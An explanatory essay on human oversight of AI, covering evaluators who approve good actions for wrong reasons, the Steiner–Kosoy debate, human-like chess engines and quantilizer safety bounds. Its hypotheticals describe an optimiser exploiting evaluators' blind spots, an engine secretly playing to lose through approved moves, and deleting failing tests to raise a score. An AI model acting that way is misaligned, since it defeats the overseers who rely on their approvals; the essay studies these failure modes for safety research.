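# Human evaluators who approve good AI actions for the wrong reasons

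## What does it mean to approve a good action for the wrong reasons?

Developers of AI systems often ask people to judge what a system does. A person may have to approve an action before the system takes it, or may score the system's behaviour so that it learns which behaviour to repeat. That person can reach the right verdict from a mistaken idea of why the action is good. Nothing goes wrong on that occasion, but the verdict did not depend on what made the action good, so it gives little assurance that the person's next verdict will be right. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), raised this difficulty in a 2021 exchange with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, using chess as an example.

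Suppose a chess engine proposes a bishop move, and a player must accept or refuse it. The player sees that the bishop will attack an undefended pawn, expects to win the pawn next turn, and accepts. In fact the player can't win the pawn, because the opponent will trap the bishop if it takes. The move is still good because it blocks an attack on the king that the player hadn't seen, but the reason the player would have given for approving it is false.

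### Verdicts and reasons

An evaluator is a person or group who judges an AI's proposed or completed actions. The evaluator approves an action by giving it a favourable verdict, whether a yes or a high score. The verdict and the reason for it can each be correct or mistaken, so an approval can take four forms.

| | Correct reason | Mistaken reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdict** | The player approves the bishop move because it stops the attack. | The player approves the bishop move because it seems to win a pawn. It wins nothing, but it stops the attack. |
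| **Mistaken verdict** | The player approves a move because it wins a pawn. It does, and it also allows checkmate. | The player approves a move because it seems to win a pawn. It wins nothing, and it allows checkmate. |

A misevaluation is an error about how good an action is or why it is good, so every case in the table involves one except that of the player who saw the attack. A player who approves the bishop move for the sake of the pawn is right for the wrong reasons. The player may later be pleasantly surprised that the move worked in an unexpected way, or may win without finding out and go on believing that pressure on the pawn was the cause. A harmful approval is approval of a harmful action, such as either of the moves that allow checkmate. The result is the same whether the player's reason was false or was true but left out what mattered.

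Evaluators also refuse good actions, which loses the benefit but lets nothing harmful through. Approving a good action for the wrong reasons belongs with approving a harmful one because the evaluator may be unable to tell them apart at the time. In either case, a chess player approves a move because it wins a pawn, and whether the move is good or harmful depends on a part of the position the player has not seen.

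### Why anyone asks for approval

One reason to train AI on human judgements is that people often cannot write down what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A designer would have to state the goal in terms of the robot's sensors, and a simple rule that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that satisfies the rule without doing what the designer wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help if the robot's body is too unlike a human one. But a person may still recognise the desired behaviour when they see it. So the researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements, and trained the agent to score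 well on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and the dataset records their preferences but not their reasons. A preference based on a misunderstanding therefore looks the same as any other. The researchers allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That is a sensible correction for slips of attention, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But an evaluator with a false idea of what makes a backflip good will make the same mistake every time, so collecting more comparisons will not correct it.

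Human approval also serves as a guard against damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this kept users safe, but warns of "approval fatigue", in which people click yes so often that they stop paying attention.

### Where the candidate actions come from

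An evaluator seldom meets an action picked at random. Something proposes candidates and something ranks them, and both affect how often misevaluations matter.

The base distribution gives the probability that a trusted source, usually a human, would take each action. In chess, it might be how often players of a certain strength choose each move in a given position. A selector then ranks actions by a score, which may be the evaluator's own or a reward model's prediction of it. Best-of-n, one of the simplest selectors, draws n candidates from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised a milder alternative, the quantilizer, which picks at random among the better-scoring actions. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015).

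Best-of-n can only return actions that the base distribution already contains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare action that exploits a flaw in the scoring depends on that action's base probability and the number of draws. An action with base probability p appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the trusted source would choose an action once in a thousand times, and the evaluator overrates it so badly that it wins whenever it appears. Best-of-n then returns it about 1% of the time with 10 draws and about 63% of the time with 1,000 draws.

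*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a bound on how far best-of-n diverges from its base distribution overall. The bound is log n − (n − 1)/n, on a measure that is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is roughly 1.4 for 10 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The bound grows slowly, but over the same range the overrated action went from a rarity to the usual result.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, reports that drawing more candidates (a larger n) improves the chance of a good response but also makes it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's errors. A selector that ranks by approval therefore favours both good actions and actions that merely look good to the evaluator, so it is not enough to measure how often the evaluator errs on ordinary actions.

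### True by luck

Philosophers have long studied beliefs that are true for reasons unconnected with the believer's grounds. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagined a man named Smith who has applied for a job. The company's president has assured Smith that another applicant, Jones, will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. He is right, but only because he himself will get the job and, unknown to him, has ten coins in his own pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to say that he knows it. Gettier used the case to argue against the view that a justified true belief is always knowledge.

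Like Smith, who reaches a true conclusion from the false belief that Jones will get the job, the chess player reaches the true conclusion that the move is good from the false belief that it wins a pawn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's recipe for building such cases, which starts with a justified false belief and changes the story so that the belief comes out true by luck. The recipe can also be reversed by taking the luck away, and this direction is the worrying one for an evaluator. Without the opponent's attack, the player would approve the same bishop move for the same reason, but the move would achieve nothing. If the bishop had been holding off a threat from its old square, the player would still approve the move, and it would lose the game.

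In a simpler example from Bertrand Russell, a person reads noon from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, but a glance a few minutes later would have produced a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses the case to explain a requirement that Timothy Williamson and others place on knowledge, that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Which cases count as similar is notoriously vague, but overseeing an AI doesn't require settling that or defining "knowledge". The example matters for oversight because a lucky verdict may not recur when circumstances change. Epistemologists treat the similar cases as hypothetical, but a selector that draws a thousand candidates actually generates many of them and keeps the ones the evaluator likes best.

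Being right by luck can be very likely. A strong engine's moves are nearly all good, so a player who approves every one of them, for any reason or none, will be right nearly every time. The player's record will look excellent, but only because the engine is strong. If the player was asked to catch the engine's occasional bad move, this record gives almost no evidence that they would.

A direct test is to change the action and see whether the approval changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, and most of those approvals are probably correct, because most commands are routine. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal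 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The other 910 testers approved a command that would have been harmful if it had been real. Presumably many of them had also correctly approved safe commands in the same session with no more care.

These are a company's own figures, published to support its decision to replace the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. The figures also don't show what the testers were thinking. Many may have approved out of habit rather than from a false belief about what a command does, though in both cases the approval doesn't depend on whether the command is dangerous. Users don't approve everything, however. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, they reject 39% of the plans.

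### When the model is the one with the wrong reasons

In a similar-sounding but better-known problem in machine learning, the model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. The usual example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans relied on the questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face.

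*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In one of its examples, a program detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

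A shortcut is the AI's mistake and a lucky approval is the evaluator's, although a change of circumstances exposes both. The image classifier is wrong about horses, whereas the chess engine may have chosen the bishop move for the right reason, in which case only the player is wrong. A researcher who examined the engine and found its calculation flawless would still not know whether the player could spot a bad move.

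Both errors can occur at once. People who took Hans's correct answers for understanding were also right for the wrong reasons, because they were mistaken about how he produced those answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar episode in which laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, but were in fact smelling the paint.

The distinction is hardest to keep when the evaluator is a model, as it now often is. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such evaluators prefer the same responses as human experts for the same reasons. They broke the experts' written explanations into separate points and measured what share of them each model's explanation matched. In one example, a user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both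 preferred the same response as the expert. The larger model, o3, gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other response broke the length limit and left out the product's name. The smaller o3-mini gave none. It praised the winning response for its emoji and for labelling itself as under 100 characters, without checking the length.

Across the test, o3-mini picked the preferred response about as often as o3 did, but it matched the experts' reasons almost 50% less. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. The method uses the human expert's reasons as the answer key, which is reasonable for short advertisements. But it would give no credit to a model that noticed a real merit the expert had missed. In the chess game, the answer key would have been the player's explanation.

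## Why might human approval fail to guide a much stronger optimiser?

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score best by some measure. If it predicts consequences far better than its evaluator, the evaluator can still reject actions that look bad, but the optimiser chooses among all those that look acceptable. Steiner's argument about how much this lets the optimiser decide was a reply to a safety condition that Kosoy had proposed six months earlier.

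### The Hippocratic principle

On 17 March 2021 Kosoy proposed that an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. Kosoy named this the Hippocratic principle. Someone who already has an AI that follows it can either run the AI or keep thinking about other designs, and the principle implies that running it is at least as good.

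The formal version is stricter than the slogan because a gain in one possible world can't offset a loss in another. For each world that the AI considers possible, let U be the value the user would expect to reach alone, and A the value to expect if the AI follows its own policy, both from the user's point of view in that world. The principle requires the average of max(0, U − A) over those worlds to be at most a small number ε. Suppose the AI gives equal odds to two worlds, and its plan would leave the user 10 points better off in one and 2 points worse off in the other. The user gains 4 points on average, but the average shortfall is 1 point, so the plan breaks the principle unless ε is at least 1.

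The condition must also hold no matter which event ends the trial. An AI can't satisfy it by making things much worse for a year and then much better, because the trial might end after six months.

An AI that always handed control back to the user would pass, but it would be useless. To be useful, it needs to know what the user would count as an improvement. In Kosoy's example, the user repeatedly reports their estimated chance of succeeding at a task. The AI makes short interventions that it predicts will raise this estimate, choosing from actions the user might have taken anyway. Kosoy states in the same discussion that this assumes the AI has reliable information about the user's habits and preferences.

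### Steiner's reply

In a reply on 19 September 2021, Steiner was unsure whether he wanted the principle, because it seemed to restrict the steps towards an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If the user must never be worse off in their own judgement, the AI can reach superhuman results only by passing through states that people recognise as good. It would have to avoid any state that looked strange or frightening, or that people could not evaluate.

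In chess, requiring a human player to approve each move would exclude some very good play, because engines beat people partly with moves that many people judge to be bad. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that programs such as AlphaZero, which learned without human games, often play in ways that people find hard to understand, even when they can query the program's analysis.

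Steiner then conceded that it was entirely plausible that someone could build an engine that plays only moves a given group of people recognise as good, yet still beats everyone in the group. Kosoy similarly expected that an AI that repeatedly steered a game towards positions its user judged good would play far better than the user but worse than an unrestricted engine, and thought this might be good enough.

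In chess, people might approve move after move for the wrong reasons, and the whole game would look to them like a series of happy surprises. Steiner argued that computers are so much stronger than people that people would misjudge a very large share of the moves that both they and the computer rank highest. He therefore doubted that a quantilizer's random choice would mostly fall on moves that people had judged correctly.

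He offered the claim as a possibility and gave no figures, but there is good reason to expect it. Suppose a player likes five moves about equally, and the engine rates one of them well above the rest. If the player could see what made that move better, they would already prefer it. So the difference in the engine's ratings comes from something the player has missed or misjudged.

That reasoning is strongest in quiet positions with several sensible moves. It is weak when the opponent has just taken the player's queen and the player can take the opponent's queen in return, because the player and the engine will choose the same move for the same reason. The share of misjudged moves therefore depends on how often each kind of position arises, which nobody can settle by argument alone.

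People often justify relying on a stronger system by saying that humans are good at judging solutions but bad at finding them. Kosoy accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that this justification doesn't cover cases in which people also seem to judge badly. Kosoy suggested treating the user instead as a good judge who lacks information that the AI has. For example, a player might trust a move because they know an exhaustive search produced it.

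### Can an engine win with moves that people recognise?

Several research groups have built programs that play well while staying close to human play, and their results bear on Steiner's concession. These programs estimate how likely a person would be to play a move, which is a rough substitute for asking someone to approve it. Players can recognise a good move they would never have found, and in a hurry they can play a move they would reject if someone else proposed it.

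Jacob and colleagues started from Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of human players at a given strength on Lichess, an online chess server. Ratings measure strength in chess, and a higher number means a stronger player. The Maia model of players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of points below them. A likely reason is that strong players calculate ahead, which a network that only predicts the next move does badly. The researchers therefore added a search that explores possible continuations, with a penalty for straying from the human model. Roughly, the search maximises

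expected result − λ × divergence from the human model.

The divergence is zero when the program chooses each move as often as the human model does. The larger λ is, the closer the program stays to that model instead of playing whatever the search rates highest.

The model without search correctly predicted 53.2% of 1900-level players' moves. Adding search with a moderate penalty raised this to 54.3%, but with the weakest penalty tested it fell to 52.4%. The researchers also played 1,000 games at each setting between the model with search and the model alone. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of the time while still predicting human moves better than the model alone. Their experiments in Go showed a similar pattern.

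Up to a point, then, a program can become stronger and more human-like at the same time. But the program won 90% of those games against a model that plays worse than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program against people, so the result does not prove that it can beat them.

There is better evidence for weak players. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to continue the records of human games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. In the paper's idealised setting, a model that chooses each move exactly as often as the players do gets the average of their results, so it can't beat the best of them. But when the trained models almost always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

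The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes in the same position, so each mistake gets few votes and the good move gets many. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the most probable move was much better than a typical one. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, and the researchers suspect that their choices were too alike for the vote to help.

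Steiner's concession therefore holds in a strong form for weak players, since a program can outplay everyone in the group by choosing the moves they would most often choose. However, these models don't rank moves by how well they serve a goal. They improve by preferring common moves to rare ones, so they can't search for moves that people overrate. This also limits how good they can get. The researchers say that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

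*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program trained on 91 million human games to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who would win. One version also used adaptive search, which went deeper where a person would think for longer. The researchers tested versions of Allie, with Maia for comparison, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The adaptive version came within 49 rating points of its opponents' level on average. It played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, who are stronger than 99.6% of players on Lichess.

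So a program can reach roughly grandmaster strength by learning only from human games. But Allie was built to match its opponents, and matching very strong players is not the same as beating them. Its judgement also isn't simply that of the players, because it learned from game results who tends to win and could have picked up signs of a winning position that the players never noticed.

The more recent *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) comes closest to the design Steiner imagined. It takes the 16 moves that the latest Maia model rates most likely and has Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, score only those. The 16 moves included the human player's choice in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7% by players rated above 3000.

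Matilda uses the engine's scores to predict people better, not to beat them. In fast games by players rated above 3000, it predicted the move played 66.1% of the time, against 60.1% for Maia alone. But an engine that simply played whichever of the 16 moves Stockfish rated highest would very probably beat the people whose moves fill the list. It would almost always play a move that Stockfish rates at least as highly as the one the human would have chosen.

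The list is a loose filter, since in a position with 30 legal moves it would allow more than half of them. The same reasoning applies to a stricter list, provided the player's approved moves include the one they would have played. If the engine's ratings are right, the best approved move then can't be worse than the player's own choice. This is less certain with a group, because the weaker members might reject the strongest member's best move. Steiner's concession is still safe for a single evaluator, at least in chess, where a strong engine's ratings are reliable. The experiments don't show whether people would understand the moves they approved.

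### How much choice does approval leave?

We can measure in bits how much choice an evaluator's approval leaves the engine. A choice between two options is one bit, and a choice among n options is log₂ n bits. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a person approves 5 of them. The engine would have about 4.9 bits of choice without the person, and it has about 2.3 bits among the approved moves, so approval has removed slightly more than half of its choice.

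Over 40 moves, the remainder comes to about 93 bits, or roughly 9 × 10²⁷ different sequences of approved moves. A stricter person who approves only two moves each time still leaves 40 bits, or about a trillion sequences. To leave none, the person would have to approve exactly one move in every position, which would mean playing the game themselves.

These numbers are an upper limit on the engine's control, because the opponent also moves, different sequences can lead to the same position, and sometimes all five approved moves have much the same result. But an engine may not need much control. Selecting an outcome that occurs in only one of a million sequences takes about 20 bits, which nine moves can provide.

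In ordinary chess this freedom is harmless. The engine has the same goal as the player, which is to win, so when the player can't choose well between moves, the engine's choice serves the player. A player who approves a winning move for a silly reason still wins. Chess might therefore show that people often approve good actions for the wrong reasons, but not that this is dangerous.

The same human approvals can lead to very different results depending on whether the engine shares the player's aim. Suppose that in one position out of twenty, independently of the others, one of the five moves the player approves loses the game. An engine that is trying to win avoids all of these losing moves. An engine that picked among the five at random would play at least one of them in about 33% of 40-move games. An engine secretly set to lose would play the first one available, and would get the chance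 in about 87% of those games.

The player makes the same mistakes in all three cases, but the engine uses them differently. A record of games with a helpful engine would give no sign of the 87%. The player's skill also matters much more when the engine is trying to lose. If a better player approved a losing move in only 1% of positions, the figure would drop from 87% to about 33%. The same improvement would not change how often the helpful engine played a losing move.

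An engine can do damage without working against the player. If a player wants to win and also to practise a particular opening, but the engine aims only to win, it will abandon the opening as soon as another approved move improves its chances even slightly. The player can refuse the move if they see this happening, but otherwise approval protects the opening only by luck. Steiner's argument therefore works only if the AI's aim leaves out something the user cares about and the user doesn't notice when the AI gives it up.

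### Turning off the stars

Steiner's other example has a mismatch of this kind. A powerful AI rates one outcome, turning off the stars until the universe is colder, enormously above everything else. People find this frightening, so they forbid the AI to do frightening things. Steiner expected the AI to keep pursuing the outcome through edge cases, meaning ways of turning off the stars that people would not find frightening. The ban removes actions based on how they look to people, but the AI still ranks the rest by its own aim.

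He then asked whether quantilization would help. Choosing at random among many high-scoring actions should stop the AI from relying on a plan that works only by exploiting some tiny detail of the world, and from behaving in ways wholly unlike its base distribution. But Steiner argued that the AI values dark stars so highly that a large share of the best-scoring actions would still lead to them. People would misjudge these actions, and the AI would know in advance that the result would be a happy surprise.

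In the chess game, the surprise was a win, which the player had wanted all along. With a much stronger optimiser, people would be surprised that something they had feared no longer frightened them, which is much weaker evidence that the outcome is good. They might have learned that their fear was mistaken, or the AI might have found the one version of a disaster that doesn't frighten them.

Kosoy said the example was unclear, but replied that a quantilizer draws its actions from what the user would do. If the user's chance of deciding to turn off the stars is far smaller than the quantilization fraction q, the AI will almost never do it either, and Kosoy's method sets q with this in mind. For instance, if the user's chance were one in a billion and q were 1%, the AI's chance would be at most one in ten million.

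The limit in this reply depends on what the user would do unprompted rather than on their judgement of the plan, so it would hold even if they would happily approve the plan once they saw it. A list of approved moves doesn't give this protection, because it treats a move the player would never have considered the same as one they play every week. But the protection also makes it harder for the AI to take good actions that the user would rarely think of, which Kosoy accepted in exchange for safety.

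Steiner answered that turning off the stars is a set of world states that the AI would very much like to reach, not an action with its own probability. The AI would get there through many smaller actions, such as signing a contract or ordering a part, and would score each by how far it helped bring about the goal. A person might easily do any one of these actions, so a rule that keeps unlikely actions unlikely would not stop any of them. Because the AI is better than people at judging where such actions lead, Steiner thought the world would probably end up in a state the AI wanted.

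The chess figures show how this could happen. An engine that always picks from the player's five most likely moves never makes a strange move, yet after 40 moves it may have reached a position that the player would almost never have reached by choosing among the same moves. Kosoy's limit would catch this if it applied to the whole game, because the player would hardly ever produce that outcome alone, but it may not catch it if it applies to each move separately.

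The rejoinder also assumes that the AI scores every small action by the AI's own long-term goal. In Kosoy's proposal, the score is the user's evaluation at the end of each short step. After Kosoy explained this, Steiner agreed that his story did not fit such an AI.

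## What does quantilization guarantee when the evaluator can be mistaken?

Kosoy's reply about the stars relied on the fact that quantilizers can raise the probability of an unlikely action only by a limited factor. This limit stays the same however badly the evaluator scores the actions, so quantilization gives some protection against an evaluator who is often mistaken, as long as harmful actions are rare enough in the base distribution.

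### Why the factor is 1/q

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer takes a base distribution, a score for every action and a quantilization fraction q. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the source of the base distribution, such as a human. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that source might take.

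Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The eligible actions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. The actions it discards get zero, and an action on the cut-off may get something in between. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now suppose each action has a cost, zero or positive, which the score may ignore entirely. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so

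expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q.

In MIRI's illustration of Taylor's result, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the evaluator's scores, so the limit would hold even if the evaluator ranked the actions by superstition.

Best-of-n has a similar upper bound. An action with probability D(a) in a single draw appears among n draws with probability at most n × D(a), so expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw.

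One can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N candidates and picking at random among the best m. Best-of-n is the case where m is 1. An action a appears N × D(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so the factor is at most N/m. Drawing 1,000 candidates and picking among the best 10 gives a factor of 100, the same as a quantilizer with q = 1%.

Taylor also proved that no strategy that keeps every action's probability within 1/q times its base probability has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The highest average score under this limit comes from giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-100 obeys the same limit as a 1% quantilizer but has a lower expected score, because about 37% of the time none of its 100 draws falls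 in the top 1%.

A strategy that exceeds the limit for even one action loses the guarantee. If it makes an action 500 times as likely as before, and all the hidden cost happens to lie in that action, the expected cost rises 500-fold. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects many attempts to blend imitation with optimisation. For example, a program might pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. If there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, so picking one multiplies its probability enormously.

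### Ten thousand actions

Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 10,000 actions, 50 of which are harmful. The person would do harm 0.5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the 100 actions that the evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator mistakes all 50 harmful actions for excellent ones, they make up half of those 100, and the chance of harm rises to 50%.

The risk falls if harmful actions are rarer or selection is weaker. The table gives the worst case for a quantilizer and best-of-n with n = 1/q, assuming the evaluator ranks every harmful action above every harmless one.

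| Harmful actions in 10,000 | q | Eligible actions | Chance of harm, quantilizer | Chance of harm, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 100 | 50% | 39% |
| 5 | 1% | 100 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 4.9% |

In all three cases, an AI that always took the top-scoring action would be certain to do harm.

The chance of harm reaches its limit only when the evaluator's errors rank harmful actions above nearly all others. If the scores were unrelated to harm, about 0.5% of the eligible actions would be harmful, as in the base distribution, and selection would add no risk. If the evaluator could recognise most harmful actions, selection would reduce the risk.

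That can happen without anyone intending it. Someone who scores changes to a program by the share of tests that pass will give a high score to a change that deletes the failing tests. Good changes score well too, but when the task is hard there may be few of them, and then the bad ones take up much of the top 1%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the same arithmetic to limit an evaluator's disappointment. If the score overestimates the value of actions by c on average under the base distribution, it overestimates the quantilizer's choices by at most c/q on average. For example, if an evaluator scores actions from 0 to 1 and overrates those in the base distribution by 0.02 on average, the average overestimate for a quantilizer with q = 10% could be as high as 0.2. With q = 1% the limit is 2, which is uninformative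 because no overestimate on this scale can exceed 1.

### Which mistakes count?

"Are misevaluations rare?" can refer to at least three rates: how often the evaluator has a mistaken reason across all actions in the base distribution, how often this happens among the actions the quantilizer selects, or how often the base distribution produces a harmful action that the evaluator approves.

The quantilizer's chance of doing harm is the base probability of an action that is both harmful and eligible, divided by q. Approving good actions for the wrong reasons therefore doesn't affect the bound. In the example with five harmful actions, the chance of harm would still be 5% even if the evaluator were wrong about why each of the other 95 eligible actions is good. The guarantee would also hold even if Steiner is right that people would misjudge most of the chess moves a quantilizer picks.

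The bound still holds when happy surprises are frequent, but it is harder to know whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 60% of the actions that a quantilizer selects. If 1% of those misjudged actions are harmful, the chance of harm is 0.6%. If 30% of them are harmful, it is 18%. The evaluator is mistaken equally often in both cases, so we can't determine the risk from the error rate alone.

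Approving a harmful action is always a misjudgement, so if the evaluator misjudged only 2% of the selected actions, at most 2% of them could be harmful. With a misjudgement rate of 60%, up to 60% could be harmful. That limit is too high to be useful, so we need other evidence that the misjudged actions are mostly harmless.

Sampling the base distribution could provide that evidence, but it would take a lot of data. To keep the chance of harm below 1% with q = 1%, harmful approvals must occur in fewer than one in 10,000 base actions. A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in N independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/N. By this rule, someone would have to examine about 30,000 base actions and find no harmful approvals.

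Examining the quantilizer's own choices takes far fewer actions, since 300 harmless ones would support the same conclusion. But those 300 come from the part of the distribution where the evaluator's errors are probably concentrated, and somebody must either carry them out or have a better way of judging them than the evaluator does. If the harm takes years to appear, neither test will reveal it in time.

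### Happy surprises can hide losses

So far the hidden costs have all been zero or positive, so an action could turn out worse than its score but not better. But happy surprises may include actions that turn out better than expected. Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee when the hidden part of an action's value can be a gain as well as a loss.

In Carey's analysis, the true value of an action is its score plus an implicit part that the designer left out. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the implicit part averages at least −k across them, on the grounds that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will still show it in practice. The best strategy then depends on how large the implicit gains and losses can be.

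If hidden gains have an upper limit, quantilization offers the best guarantee, however large the hidden losses. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes from taking the top-scoring action or imitating the demonstrations, and a quantilizer does worse than the better of the two. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Where hidden gains are limited, the quantilizer's expected value is at least

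its average score − k/q − g(1 − q)/q,

where g is the most by which any action can exceed its score. If g is zero, the last term disappears and the formula is Taylor's bound again.

A large loss is possible even when g is small. Suppose 99% of actions are 1 point better than their scores and the remaining 1% are 99 points worse. The errors cancel, so the scores are right on average. But if the bad 1% also score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% always picks one of them and does 99 points worse than the score predicts, as the formula allows.

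An evaluator who watched actions drawn from the base distribution for a while would see almost nothing but good surprises. These gains would offset the occasional disaster, so the average would look reassuring. The bound on harm still holds in this example if losses are counted separately, because one action in a hundred is harmful, and dividing that by q = 1% gives an upper limit of 100% on the chance of harm. Averaging gains with losses hides this, so anyone estimating the risk has to leave the gains out.

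A quantilizer can also lose benefits that the evaluator doesn't score. Suppose nurses often chat with patients on their rounds and sometimes notice this way that one is getting worse. If the hospital scores rounds only by speed, a quantilizer trained on its nurses would favour rounds without any chat, though none of the rounds it picks would contain a harmful act. We could count the missing conversation as a harm, but if one in five of the nurses' rounds already lacks it, dividing that rate by a q of 1% gives an upper limit of 20, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

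MIRI mentions Taylor's related finding that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Driving a car or running a hospital ward plausibly fits that description better than choosing a film.

### Where would a trusted distribution come from?

The guarantee compares a quantilizer with its base distribution, so it is only as reassuring as that distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its error rate or decide on an acceptable risk. Setting q is easy once the error rate and acceptable risk are known. For example, if one in 10,000 draws from the base distribution is a harmful action that evaluators approve, and the operators accept a 1% chance of harm, q can be as small as 1%.

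Operators would be tempted to reduce q further because the scores tend to improve when they do. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance may seem to improve until it fails, possibly suddenly. In the example with 50 harmful actions, the average score would rise with each reduction in q, but the worst-case chance of harm would also rise, from 5% at q = 10% to 50% at q = 1%. At q = 0.5%, only the 50 harmful actions would be left, so harm would be certain.

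Difficult tasks require a small q. If people would hit on a good plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find such a plan reliably. Harmful approvals would then have to be much rarer than one in a million, which is a demanding standard for human behaviour. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) raises this worry about a scheme that uses quantilizers to choose among question-answering systems, whose answers then guide the next round of choice. Demski expects that for every system that fits the human data and has the intended values, there are many equally coherent systems with different values. The chance of catastrophe could then exceed q, in which case the bound would guarantee nothing.

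Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do. The obvious substitute is a model trained to predict human behaviour, but the model will make mistakes, and selection can magnify them. Suppose the model assigns a total probability of only 0.5% to actions that no person would take, which is excellent by most standards. If those actions score well, they could still make up half of what a 1% quantilizer chooses from.

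Even with perfect predictions of what people would do, a quantilizer can choose a mistake. In many situations, people almost always do the obvious thing. If someone would do it 99% of the time, a 1% quantilizer may choose entirely from the other 1%, which could consist of clever ideas or of slips and misunderstandings. The quantilizer relies on the evaluator's score to distinguish them, and the evaluator may be mistaken.

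A mild optimiser, which aims only for a good-enough result, could get one by building a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser would be bizarre under its base distribution. That depends on whose behaviour the distribution describes. An engineer planning delivery routes may well write an optimisation program, and nobody would find it strange. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent.

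### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with few bits to spend?

A different objection is that quantilizing limits an AI less than it appears to. *Quantilization*, an online index of posts on the subject, lists a November 2021 post by the user itaibn0 whose title equates a quantilizer with an "Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output".

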